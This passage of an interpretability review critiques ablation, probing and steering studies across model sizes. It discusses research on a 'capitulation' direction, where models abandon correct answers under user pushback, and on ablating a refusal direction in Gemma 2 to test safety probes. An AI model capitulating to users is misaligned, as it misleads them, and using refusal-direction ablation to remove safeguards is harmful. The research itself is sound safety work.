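The extra sequences generally increased induction activity but didn't make the models more dependent on induction heads. At every size, removing these heads did the most damage to the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz distinguish between eliciting a mechanism and making it "load-bearing", and suggest that the added sequences created several redundant induction heads. Their measurements also show why a head's induction score can't replace an ablation. The highest scores were below 0.5 in the 1-billion-parameter models and almost 1 in the smaller ones, but removing the heads did comparable damage in both.

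Sabry and Belz found that induction heads mattered more than random heads even at 1 billion parameters, which appears to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's results, but both studies could be right about the models they tested. Sabry and Belz describe no step that spares function-vector heads, so some of the damage may come from heads with both functions. Their rule also selects at least one head from every layer, which means at least 12 of 144 heads (8.3%) in the smallest model and 30 of 720 (4.2%) in the largest. Their largest model is also at the lower edge of the size range in which Yin and Steinhardt found no effect beyond that of random ablation.

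### Does attention design matter more than size?

If removing one head does less damage in a larger model, the cause may be the model's design rather than its size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of the attention layers predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does. The study compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

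In Pythia, each head has its own query, key and value. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value to save memory. In the three Qwen models, six or seven query heads share each key and value pair. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to reduce the model's performance by 80%.

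| Model | John and Mary | Repeated sequences | Facts this model knows | Facts all three models in the family know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Taken at face value, the counts support Venkatesh. Every Qwen model needs fewer removals than every Pythia model, across a 14-fold range of sizes within Qwen. (The text gives eight removals instead of one for facts in the smallest Qwen model, which would not change the ordering on the shared facts.)

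However, removing a shared value in Qwen disables all six or seven query heads that use it, while a removal in Pythia disables only one. Counted in query heads, the Qwen circuits for John and Mary contain six or seven, more than any of the Pythia circuits for the same task. For repeated sequences, the Qwen circuits contain up to 14, 36 and 42, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. These Qwen counts could be lower if some removals affected the same group. Qwen remains clearly more concentrated only on shared facts.

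Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour may still care that one edit is enough, however many query heads it affects. For that purpose, the shared value is a reasonable unit. But with that unit, the comparison mainly shows that grouped-query attention lets one edit disable more query heads at once. It doesn't show whether the computation is spread over fewer heads.

The number of heads also varies with model size within each family. On facts that each Pythia model knows, it falls from 135 to 4 as the model grows. On facts that all three know, it falls to 50 and then rises to 93. The first comparison uses different questions for each model, so it mixes the effect of size with that of difficulty. Also, Pythia-160M has only 144 heads, so a set of 135 contains 94% of them and is hardly a circuit.

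In Qwen, the most important head for the John and Mary task is in the last layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the two larger ones. For facts, it moves from the fifth layer to the first. Venkatesh describes this as a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The finding therefore fails to carry over on Trott's positional axis, even between models with the same attention design.

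The first-layer result may not be specific to these tasks. Every later layer depends on what the first one adds, so disabling a large part of the first layer could damage many abilities at once. For the task with names, Venkatesh's control was to remove a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. A better control would have removed other shared values from the first layer, much as Huang matched random heads by layer, and measured the effect on unrelated text.

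The removals may also have inserted misleading information. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the top head changed the average logit difference for John and Mary from 1.37 to −1.03, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

The apparent absence of a circuit for repeated sequences in Pythia-160M may depend on the prompt. The model did worse than chance on Venkatesh's prompts, so there was no behaviour for the ablation to destroy. But it did well on the copying task used by Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose prompts repeated five words instead of a single token.

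Even with perfectly matched interventions, the comparison could not separate attention design from everything else that differs between the families:

```
Family ──> attention design ────────────> concentration
Family ──> data, tokenizer, training ───> concentration
```

Venkatesh acknowledges this limitation. The six models include three from each family, so they provide only one comparison between families. The prompts for facts also differed, because Pythia had to complete a sentence while Qwen answered a question. To isolate the effect of design, a researcher would have to train matched models with and without shared keys and values.

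Sabry and Belz's models offer a partial check because they use grouped-query attention at every size but, like Pythia, were trained on the Pile. Removing the strongest induction heads from every layer of the versions trained on natural text lowered their few-shot scores by 15% to 23%, much less than the collapse Venkatesh found in Qwen. The tasks differ, so this is weak evidence that sharing keys and values doesn't by itself concentrate a behaviour in one place.

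The same confound affects claims about size. Venkatesh notes that most frontier models now use grouped-query attention or a similar design, so comparing an older small model with a recent large one changes the attention design as well as the size.

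## Directions and sparse features across model sizes

Every transformer has attention heads, so a researcher can search a second model for a head with the same role. But researchers have to fit a new direction in each model, because a larger model's residual stream usually has more dimensions and a given coordinate has no fixed meaning across models. If ablating the new direction has a smaller effect, the second model may rely less on the feature, or the new direction may capture it less well.

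Refusal is the best-known positive case. Researchers have reported that in many chat models, a single direction largely controls whether the model declines a request. Results for other behaviours are more mixed.

### A direction for giving in to pushback

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They registered their hypotheses and thresholds in advance, then tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three of Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion.

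Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. The user then doubted the answer, cited an expert, expressed distress or said that other people disagreed, with five wordings for each kind of objection. Another language model graded the second reply. If the first answer was correct, the second reply counted as a flip if it committed to a wrong answer and as a hold if it was still correct.

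To fit the direction, the researchers used only the set *Q* of questions on which a model flipped after some objections and held after others. They took the activation *h* at the last token of the prompt, before the model's second reply, and averaged the difference between flips and holds within each question:

$$w = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(\bar h_q^{\text{flip}} - \bar h_q^{\text{hold}}\right)$$

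Comparing replies to the same question stops the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones. The researchers scored each question with a direction fitted on the other questions. A direction passed their test if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average score for shuffled labels. They ablated the direction in three of the eight models.

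| Model | Questions in *Q* | AUROC | Passed | Flips before ablation | Change in points [95% interval] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | No | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | No | 24.0% | −2.1 [−5.9, +2.1] |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | No | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | Yes | 17.8% | −4.8 [−8.3, −1.2] |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | Yes | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | No | – | – |
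| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | No | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | Yes | 21.2% | +1.4 [−2.0, +4.8] |

For the ablation, the researchers projected the direction out of the residual stream at every layer. They used questions that were not used in the fit, and kept only those that the model first answered correctly both with and without the ablation. In Qwen2.5-7B, this left 150 questions. With four objections to each, the number of flips fell from about 107 to about 78, so almost three quarters remained. The share of replies that committed to no answer barely changed (2.0% before and 1.5% after), so the model was keeping its answer more often rather than evading the question.

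As a negative control, the study ablated the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had failed the test. This doesn't show how removing an arbitrary direction would affect Qwen2.5-7B. Showing that would require ablating a matched random direction in the 7B model. The researchers also didn't refit a probe after the ablation, so a new probe might still have detected capitulation.

The registered plan also required an ablation in Qwen2.5-14B, because that model's direction had passed. Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that run under a spending rule they had set in advance. The study therefore has no ablation result for models above 8 billion parameters.

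### Comparing the effects directly

The table seems to show that the direction matters at 7 billion parameters but not at 1.5 billion, because only the larger Qwen model's interval excludes zero. To support that conclusion, the two effects have to differ from each other. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, which gives standard errors of 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the errors are independent, then for two effects *d₁* and *d₂*

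$$z = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

| Comparison with Qwen2.5-7B | Difference in points | *z* | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7 | 1.0 | −2.6 to 8.0 |

The difference is clearer between two families at almost the same size than between the two Qwen models, which differ mainly in size. The Qwen data are compatible with both no difference and a large one. Even an effect of exactly zero in Qwen2.5-1.5B would have given a *z* of only about 1.8, so this comparison was unlikely to detect a difference.

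These calculations are approximate because the models answered many of the same questions, so their errors may be correlated. The Llama result also doesn't rule out a small effect. Its interval extends to −2.0 and the interval for Qwen2.5-7B extends to −1.2, so the reduction could be the same in both models, at between one and two points.

Aamir and Bin Adil report a fault that particularly affects the Llama result. To edit activations, they had to generate replies with different software from the rest of the study. In that software, 13% of Llama's replies fell into repetition loops both with and without the ablation, compared with under 1% in the usual software. Because the rate was the same in both conditions, the loops don't favour either one. They may have diluted an effect, but 13% is too small a share to hide one as large as Qwen's. They also mean the ablated Llama behaved differently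 from the same model elsewhere in the study.

Numerical precision also affected the results. When the researchers stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, about one reply in ten received a different grade, so they ran everything in 32 bits. Many of these changes would cancel out in an average, but an effect of 4.8 points is small enough for the rest to matter. Two teams could therefore disagree about the same direction in the same model because they used different precision.

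### Whether a better probe predicts a larger effect

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance because the only clear effect occurred in the model with the highest AUROC. If one of the three models had shown an effect for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be that model. The changes in the flip rate, in order of increasing AUROC, are −2.1, +1.4 and −4.8 points, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with probe quality. The AUROC scores have no error ranges, and model family could explain the contrast just as well.

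The postponed ablation would have helped to separate these explanations. The direction in Qwen2.5-14B has an AUROC of 0.720, close to Llama's 0.710, so Aamir and Bin Adil predict that ablating it would have no effect. If family or size matters instead, the 14B model should behave more like Qwen2.5-7B.

There is a simple reason to expect some link between the quality of the fit and the effect. Suppose that a model represents a feature as *s* times a unit direction *u*, and that the fitted direction has cosine *c* with *u*. Removing the fitted direction leaves a coordinate along *u* of

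$$s(1-c^2)$$

Ablating a fitted direction removes 81% of the feature if its cosine with the feature's true direction is 0.9, but only 25% if the cosine is 0.5. A noisier fit therefore weakens the ablation even if the model relies on the feature just as much. If ablation effects grew with AUROC across model sizes, this alone wouldn't show that larger models use the feature more.

Part of the AUROC may also come from the text of the objection. The model saw each question once with each kind of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds. Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 49 questions after simple doubt but not after distress, and on only 15 after distress but not after simple doubt. A direction that detected simple doubt would therefore score above chance. In that model, 57% of first-layer heads also exceeded their own shuffled-label thresholds, although Aamir and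 Bin Adil argue that this layer is too early to encode whether the model will give in.

This confound could produce an apparent trend with size. In the seven models with at least 61 questions in *Q*, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.86 between the AUROC and the gap between these two kinds of objection, measured by the odds ratio in either direction. Adding the smallest model lowers the correlation to 0.64. But when the researchers fitted a separate direction within each kind of objection, these directions pointed partly the same way as the main direction, with cosines of 0.28 to 0.81. The main direction therefore detects more than the user's wording, but the wording may explain some of the rise in AUROC.

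The Llama models add little evidence about the effect of model size. Meta made the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions by pruning the 8-billion-parameter model and training them further on the outputs of larger Llama models. The gradual rise in AUROC across the Llama models may partly reflect what the smaller ones inherited from the larger ones.

### Readable after 1,000 steps

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared probing with steering in six Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. On four groups of short tasks, a logistic probe for the target variable reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how much the right answer's logit rose relative to the best alternative's. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step,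 the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions of the same length.

Xun concludes that models represent a variable long before it affects their output. At step 1,000, the three largest models could barely do the tasks, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.57 for their own answer scores. But a probe that succeeds this early may be detecting particular words or a template that give the label away, which it can do even when activations carry little more than word identity. Probing the untrained models would test this, since a similar score with random weights would show that the probe's success does not depend on training. The study starts at step 1,000 and does not include this test.

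Steering also tests something different from ablation. Suppose the output is *Y = min(A, 1)* and *A* is normally 2. Adding 1 to *A* doesn't change the output, but deleting *A* lowers it from 1 to 0, so the model depends on *A*. Xun's null results therefore leave open whether the models need the direction.

The size of the push relative to normal activations also varied. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical coordinate along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so adding 1 was about 26 times the typical value at first and less than half of it by the end. Xun also found no response at other strengths, but doesn't say which strengths were tested.

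Xun also divides the steering effect by the typical coordinate, gets ratios of about 0.1% in the largest models, and infers that the output depends less and less on the direction. This inference is doubtful because a coordinate of size *C* contributes roughly *e × C* to the score, where *e* is the change in score per unit along the direction. If *e* stays constant, a growing coordinate contributes more to the output. The absolute effects were also tiny, at no more than 0.016 for a push of 1, which is below the study's noise level for the two largest models.

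Only one of the 48 combinations had a significant positive effect, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000 (*z* = 2.49). If none of the directions had a real effect, there would still be about a two-thirds chance of at least one *z* above 2. The effect also appeared on separate development data (*z* = 2.04), but that test used the same direction, so it isn't independent confirmation of the direction. The four significant negative effects are harder to attribute to chance, but they all occurred within the first 2,000 steps, when the models had hardly learned the tasks.

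The study leaves open whether the delay changes with model size. Xun's estimate of that change has an interval from −0.722 to +0.438, so the delay could shrink or grow as models get larger. A repeat on OLMo 2, another openly documented model family, covered only two sizes. Xun also found that a public copy of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different snapshot labels. Anyone using that copy could mistake the file error for a stable period in training, so Xun used a verified version for the results.

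### Steering 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested two other ways of steering in 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. Both methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a single vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads with the highest function-vector scores. The researchers add it to the activation on a prompt without examples. A task vector is a complete activation from a prompt with five examples, and they use it to replace the activation at the same layer.

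The table shows how often steering recovered a given share of the accuracy that the same model reached with five examples.

| Share of accuracy recovered | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| Over 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| Over 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The researchers tried 2 to 1,024 heads, eight strengths and every layer, and kept the best result. The middle column is optimistic because the best of many settings on 50 test words will look good partly by luck. Even so, almost a quarter of the model-task combinations never recovered more than half of their accuracy.

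The settings that worked in one model often failed in another. In GPT-J, which earlier work had studied, performance levelled off after about ten heads. In Mistral 7B, the function vector for capitals had no useful effect until it contained 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. A researcher who used about ten heads in Mistral would have concluded that the method fails there.

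Function vectors showed no clear pattern with model size. Task vectors were more dependable in large models, working reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. Those seven also differ from the smaller models in training data and design, so size isn't the only possible reason. Da Silva and colleagues found no explanation in the number of layers and heads, the type of attention or other design choices. As with Xun's results, a failure to steer a model doesn't show that it makes no use of the information.

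### Planning one word ahead

Sparse units allow a more specific test than a single direction does. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used them to study planning in five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They count this choice as planning only if an internal representation of "accountant" causes the model both to choose "an" and to write "accountant" later.

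The researchers used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate an MLP's output from its input. They looked for units that were active at the end of the prompt and either raised the logit of the expected noun or were most active on texts containing it. Setting these units to zero on prompts that a model got right lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying their activations by five on prompts that it got wrong raised that probability sharply. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a". Zeroing the same number of random active units occasionally did some harm, but boosting random units didn't help.

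The planning units work largely through other units. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other units fixed, the edits had much weaker effects, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. This makes it unlikely that the "accountant" units simply happen to raise the logit of "an".

Success increased with size. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The zeroing test can't show whether planning units are necessary in those two models, because they had no correct "an" choices to disrupt. The number of active planning units is more informative. The two smallest models seldom had any. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer when they failed than when they succeeded, and the largest had many in both cases.

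Boosting the units also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models already had a mechanism for choosing the article based on the planned noun but often failed to activate it. In a similar task, the small models could work out how many dogs were left but wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests that their failures don't come from not knowing the answer.

In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", few planning units were active, and editing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3 is weaker in Spanish, but a transcoder can also miss features that the model has. They raise this possibility for numbers, where planning units were common for 1 but rarer for larger values.

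Planning further ahead was weaker at every size. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, the researchers suppressed the units for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the units influenced the rhyme but did not clearly influence the words before it.

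Hanna and Ameisen also show why a probe isn't enough to establish planning. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduces an animal. Before the models wrote anything, a small non-linear probe could predict the animal with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama 3 8B and about 0.6 in Qwen3 8B. The researchers then replaced the activations at the prompt's last position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. Every model tested switched to that animal in under 10% of cases and usually kept its original one.

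The probe may have picked up something about the story that makes one animal more likely, without the model having chosen it. The patch shows that the information the probe found at the last position rarely determines which animal appears. It doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere. It also left the first sentence in place, and the model could still use that sentence to arrive at the same animal.

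### How the autoencoder changes the comparison

A sparse feature depends on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as well as on the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied units that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". These are easier to compare than most units because it is clear which output each should affect. They removed a unit's contribution and measured how far the logit of its word fell. As a control, they removed other units of similar activation strength from the same SAE. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing the single-word units lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers.

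The difference in effect between models depended on the SAE. Cho and colleagues used two kinds of SAE on the same two Gemma models. GemmaScope is a published collection with 16,384 units per layer in these models. BatchTopK has 32,768 and limits how many are active in each batch. The table gives the average change in the word's logit when they removed a unit in the last quarter of the layers.

| SAE | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
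|---|---|---|
| GemmaScope | −0.043 | −0.262 |
| BatchTopK | −0.229 | −0.182 |

The effect is six times larger in the larger model with GemmaScope SAEs, but slightly larger in the smaller model with BatchTopK SAEs. Researchers who used only one kind of SAE could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, depending on which kind they used. Neither comparison isolates model size, because the models belong to different generations of Gemma.

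Cho and colleagues argue that results differ more between kinds of SAE than between model sizes. Another of their measures is the share of units whose removal leaves the word's rank, read at the same layer, within twice its previous value. In Gemma 3 1B, this share is 90.8% with GemmaScope and 68.4% with BatchTopK. With GemmaScope, it falls only from 70.6% in Gemma 2 2B to 62.1% in Gemma 2 9B. But in Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of SAE differ by less than three points, so the choice of SAE doesn't always matter more than model size.

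The paper's most striking contrast is harder to interpret because it could come from the SAEs, the models or both. With LlamaScope, a third collection, 96% to 98% of units could be removed without much change in rank. The abstract presents this as a difference on the same base model, but the researchers used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and they didn't use the other two kinds of SAE on either model.

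A difference in relative depth can also look like an effect of model size. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a unit in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit of the unit's word 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Layer 12 is almost halfway through that model's 26 layers but less than a third of the way through the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, so comparing layer 12 in both models would mix the effect of depth with the effect of size.

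### Matching sparse features between models

To test whether a feature keeps its effect in another model, a researcher first has to find its counterpart there. The two features' directions can't be compared directly if the models have different widths. For example, an activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers and one in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304, so the cosine between a direction in one model and a direction in the other is undefined.

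Cho and colleagues compared written explanations of units in GPT-2 small and Gemma, and found a Gemma counterpart for 87 of GPT-2 small's 364 single-word units (24%). The rate was 33% for proper nouns and 14% for function words such as "the". Two units with matching explanations may still affect the output differently.

Matching is difficult even within one model, as Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, found with networks that process images. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer from different random starts and paired their units so that the directions agreed as closely as possible. Li then removed a unit, separately removed its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output, *δ* and *δ′*:

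$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

The sums run over a set of test images. A pair passed if *ε* was at most 0.25, so a partner whose effect points the same way can pass even if that effect is half as large. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of units. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an SAE with random directions, so the passes weren't accidental.

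Two units can have the same direction and still fail because they are active in different places. At the edited layer, the mismatch between their contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between the two directions, *ρ* is the similarity of their activation patterns and *r* is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Suppose that the directions are identical and the strengths are equal, so that *c* and *r* are both 1. If the activation patterns have a similarity of 0.8, the mismatch is 0.4, which is above the limit. Li found that this quantity predicted whether a pair would pass with at most 1.3% errors in each setting on the first test images, although Li added this analysis after seeing the main results.

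Li didn't test language models, so these percentages may not apply to them. But the experiment shows that a feature's ablation effect can fail to carry over even when the network is the same. If 40% of matched features keep their effect between a small and a large model, that could be a serious failure or close to the best possible result, depending on how many keep it between two SAEs trained on the small model. Measuring this across sizes also requires an output that both models share. The Pythia models have the same vocabulary, so *δ* could be the change in the log-probability of each possible next token.

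## What a study must include to claim that a model uses a feature

A weak ablation effect in a large model has several possible explanations. The model may not use the feature, the fitted direction may be poor, the information may still be in the layer, later components may have compensated, or the task may be too easy for the damage to show. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a problem of identifiability. They ask researchers to name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question, and check whether the evidence rules out other values. Explanations that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class, and the evidence supports only what they all have in common.

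The paper also uses this to explain why findings fail to generalise. If every text that changes in sentiment also changes in topic, a direction fitted on those texts could represent either. More texts of the same kind won't help, because both explanations predict the same results on them. They predict different results on texts in which only the topic changes, so a finding about sentiment could fail there. A result carries over to a new setting, such as a larger model, if all the remaining explanations predict the same result there. The paper doesn't say which findings will pass this test and leaves the conditions for transfer mostly to future research.

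Joshi and colleagues also argue that ablation alone can't establish that a feature is necessary, because necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input. This is easier to test in a neural network than in a patient in a drug trial, since a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the feature. The result without the feature still depends on what value replaces it and whether later components are allowed to respond to the change, so the claim has to specify both.

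Each step of the design below removes one competing explanation.

| Step | Error it excludes |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim, its scope and the smallest effect that matters | Adjusting the claim to fit the result |
| 2. Select the feature on some prompts and test it on others | Mistaking a lucky fit for a feature |
| 3. Show that the intact model can do the task | Looking for damage to a behaviour the model lacks |
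| 4. Check that the ablation removed the information | Calling a feature unnecessary while the model still has it |
| 5. Compare with matched random controls | Blaming the feature for damage that any similar edit would do |
| 6. Use two kinds of ablation | Blaming the feature for the effect of the replacement value |
| 7. Test restoration or steering as well as removal | Missing a feature that has several carriers |
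| 8. Measure unrelated behaviour | Mistaking a general-purpose part for a specific one |
| 9. Repeat with other wordings and tasks | Generalising from one prompt template |

### Stating the claim

A testable claim might read: "In Pythia-410M, removing linear information about the subject's number at layer 8 lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong verb by at least 0.5 more than removing matched random directions, on English sentences with one noun between subject and verb." In their proposed checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask for the limits of the claim, for example whether it covers other languages or larger models.

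Published claims are often worded less carefully. In a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, AI models classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could imply more than the method supports. That share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excluded. The estimate is rough, since the results from individual AI annotators ranged from 34% to 66%.

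A study must also define its outcome before the researchers see the data. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Aamir and Bin Adil found that a user's distress caused fewer flips to a wrong answer than simple doubt did (odds ratio 0.41). When they also counted replies that committed to no answer, the effect reversed direction but was not significant (odds ratio 1.47). A researcher who chose between these definitions after seeing the data could have reported either pattern.

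### Selecting the feature and checking the behaviour

An earlier study, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), shows how easily a false direction can appear. It began with 52 replies to 13 questions and activations of 1,536 numbers. With about 30 dimensions per reply, a direction can separate the data it was fitted on under almost any labelling. The AUROC was 0.81 on those replies but 0.53 on questions left out of the fit. A study has to leave out whole questions because replies to the same question are nearly duplicates. As the sample grew to 355 replies, the AUROC on the fitted data fell from 0.79 to 0.62.

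Searching many locations creates the same problem. In their later study, Aamir and Bin Adil scored all 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, then shuffled the labels and repeated the search 200 times. In 5% of the shuffles, the best head reached an AUROC of at least 0.821, so a head with 0.80 would have been unremarkable. A fair test compares the best head with the best result of an equally wide search on shuffled labels.

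A positive control tests whether the method can find a direction that is known to exist. Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether their method could distinguish prompts that included an objection from the user from prompts that didn't, and it did so perfectly in every model. This shows that the code works, but the control was easy because the two kinds of prompt differ in length and format. Planting a signal about as weak as the expected feature would show whether the method could have detected that feature.

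Baseline performance can reveal errors in the measurement as well as in the model. In one early run, the grading software gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 100% on trivia because it searched each verdict for "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT". With that software, an ablation that made the model answer wrongly could not have lowered the score. The baseline score should also be low enough to rise and high enough to fall after an ablation, so studies usually need to report logit differences alongside accuracy.

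After the ablation, a refitted probe shows whether the information is gone. If it isn't, a null result says nothing about necessity.

### An ablation check for safety probes

Developers may want to use one direction both to detect an unwanted behaviour and to suppress it. They commonly check that the direction separates examples and that steering along it changes the behaviour. One independent researcher has proposed a third check, in which developers remove the direction at every token and calculate a 95% interval for the change in how often the behaviour occurs. The direction passes if the interval excludes zero on the expected side.

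The third check can fail when the other two succeed. In Gemma 2, steering with the difference-in-means direction for refusal worked, but ablating that direction made refusals 3 percentage points more common. The researcher then refitted the direction after removing the largest source of variation within each class, and ablating the new direction made refusals 17 points less common.

The proposed explanation is that the first direction mixed refusal with a confound, such as the formality of the request. Deleting a mixed direction still equalises the class averages on the prompts used to fit it. But if formality doesn't correlate with refusal in the test prompts, most of the refusal feature remains after the deletion. This supports testing on prompts where the suspected confound and refusal aren't correlated.

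A wide interval around zero is compatible with a large effect as well as no effect, so an interval that includes zero does not justify the proposal's conclusion that no linear direction in the layer controls the behaviour.

### Three conditions for a grammar detector

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, set out several conditions that had to hold together. They looked for SAE units that detect ungrammatical sentences and make them less probable. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, covering 13 grammatical phenomena, and removed the units that were most active on the ungrammatical sentence relative to the grammatical one. The hypothesis had to meet three conditions in the same layer:

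1. The ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and by more than when the same number of random units is removed.
2. The log-probability of the grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, and does not differ significantly from the result with random units.
3. The ablation favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than random removal does.

The first condition is usefully strict, because general damage would be more likely to lower a sentence's probability than to raise it. It still held with statistical significance in 59 of the 78 combinations of phenomenon and model. All three conditions held with significance in only one combination, in GPT-2 small. A researcher who had tested only the first condition might have reported grammar detectors in all six models. The results for the other conditions suggest that many of these units affect the probability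 of sentences in general.

Hardy and Padó state their conditions clearly, but their third condition doesn't isolate the ablation's effect. They calculate it from the probabilities after the ablation, without subtracting the model's original preference. In GPT-2 small, removing the units for errors like "these book" raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and of grammatical ones by 0.05, as expected if the units detect those errors. This phenomenon still failed the third condition because the model continued to prefer the grammatical sentences. For another phenomenon, the ablation lowered the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences more than that of grammatical ones, yet the result counted as a pass before the significance test. Failing the third condition is therefore weaker evidence against detectors than it appears.

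The random units also matched the selected ones only in number. Units chosen for a large difference in activation are probably more active than average, so removing them makes a larger change. Matching the random units on activation strength too would test the first condition more strictly.

### Other wordings and other tasks

A feature can remain readable when the prompt changes and still lose much of its effect. *From Correlation to Cause* tested its name-selective units in GPT-2 small on a reworded version of the John and Mary task, using sentences such as "it was John who handed a drink to". The units were almost as active as before and still identified the names perfectly, but the average damage from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, and for the name "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The main name-mover head barely changed, so the rewording affected the circuit less than it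 affected the units.

The ten selected units also failed to generalize to new names. For each of the eight names that the researcher had left out of the SAE's training prompts, the most active unit was one of three others. A claim that the selected units were the units for names in general would therefore have been wrong, though a claim limited to the 16 names in the training prompts could still be right.

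The behaviour may depend on the wording. In their first study, Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama 3.2 1B changed its answer more often when an objection expressed distress than when it expressed simple doubt, with an odds ratio of 4.0. When they used five wordings for each kind of objection instead of one, the odds ratio was 0.86 and not significant. If they had looked for a mechanism behind the original difference, they would have been explaining the effect of particular sentences.

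### Steering or ablation?

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, argue that ablation understates the role of individual SAE units. They studied how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant character and the roles users assign to it. One concept may be split across several units, so removing one leaves the others in place. The same information may also be at several token positions, and later layers can recover it from any of them. In a preliminary check, removing a single unit rarely changed the behaviour the researchers associated with it.

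They therefore steered each unit up and down by twice its peak activation and used a language model to check 72 replies for a consistent change. The preliminary check supports this choice only if evidence other than steering had already linked the units to the behaviours. Otherwise, a disagreement between the two methods doesn't show which one is wrong.

Random directions can also pass a steering test. The study ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed in layers 9, 17 and 22, respectively. A visible change after strong steering is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction.

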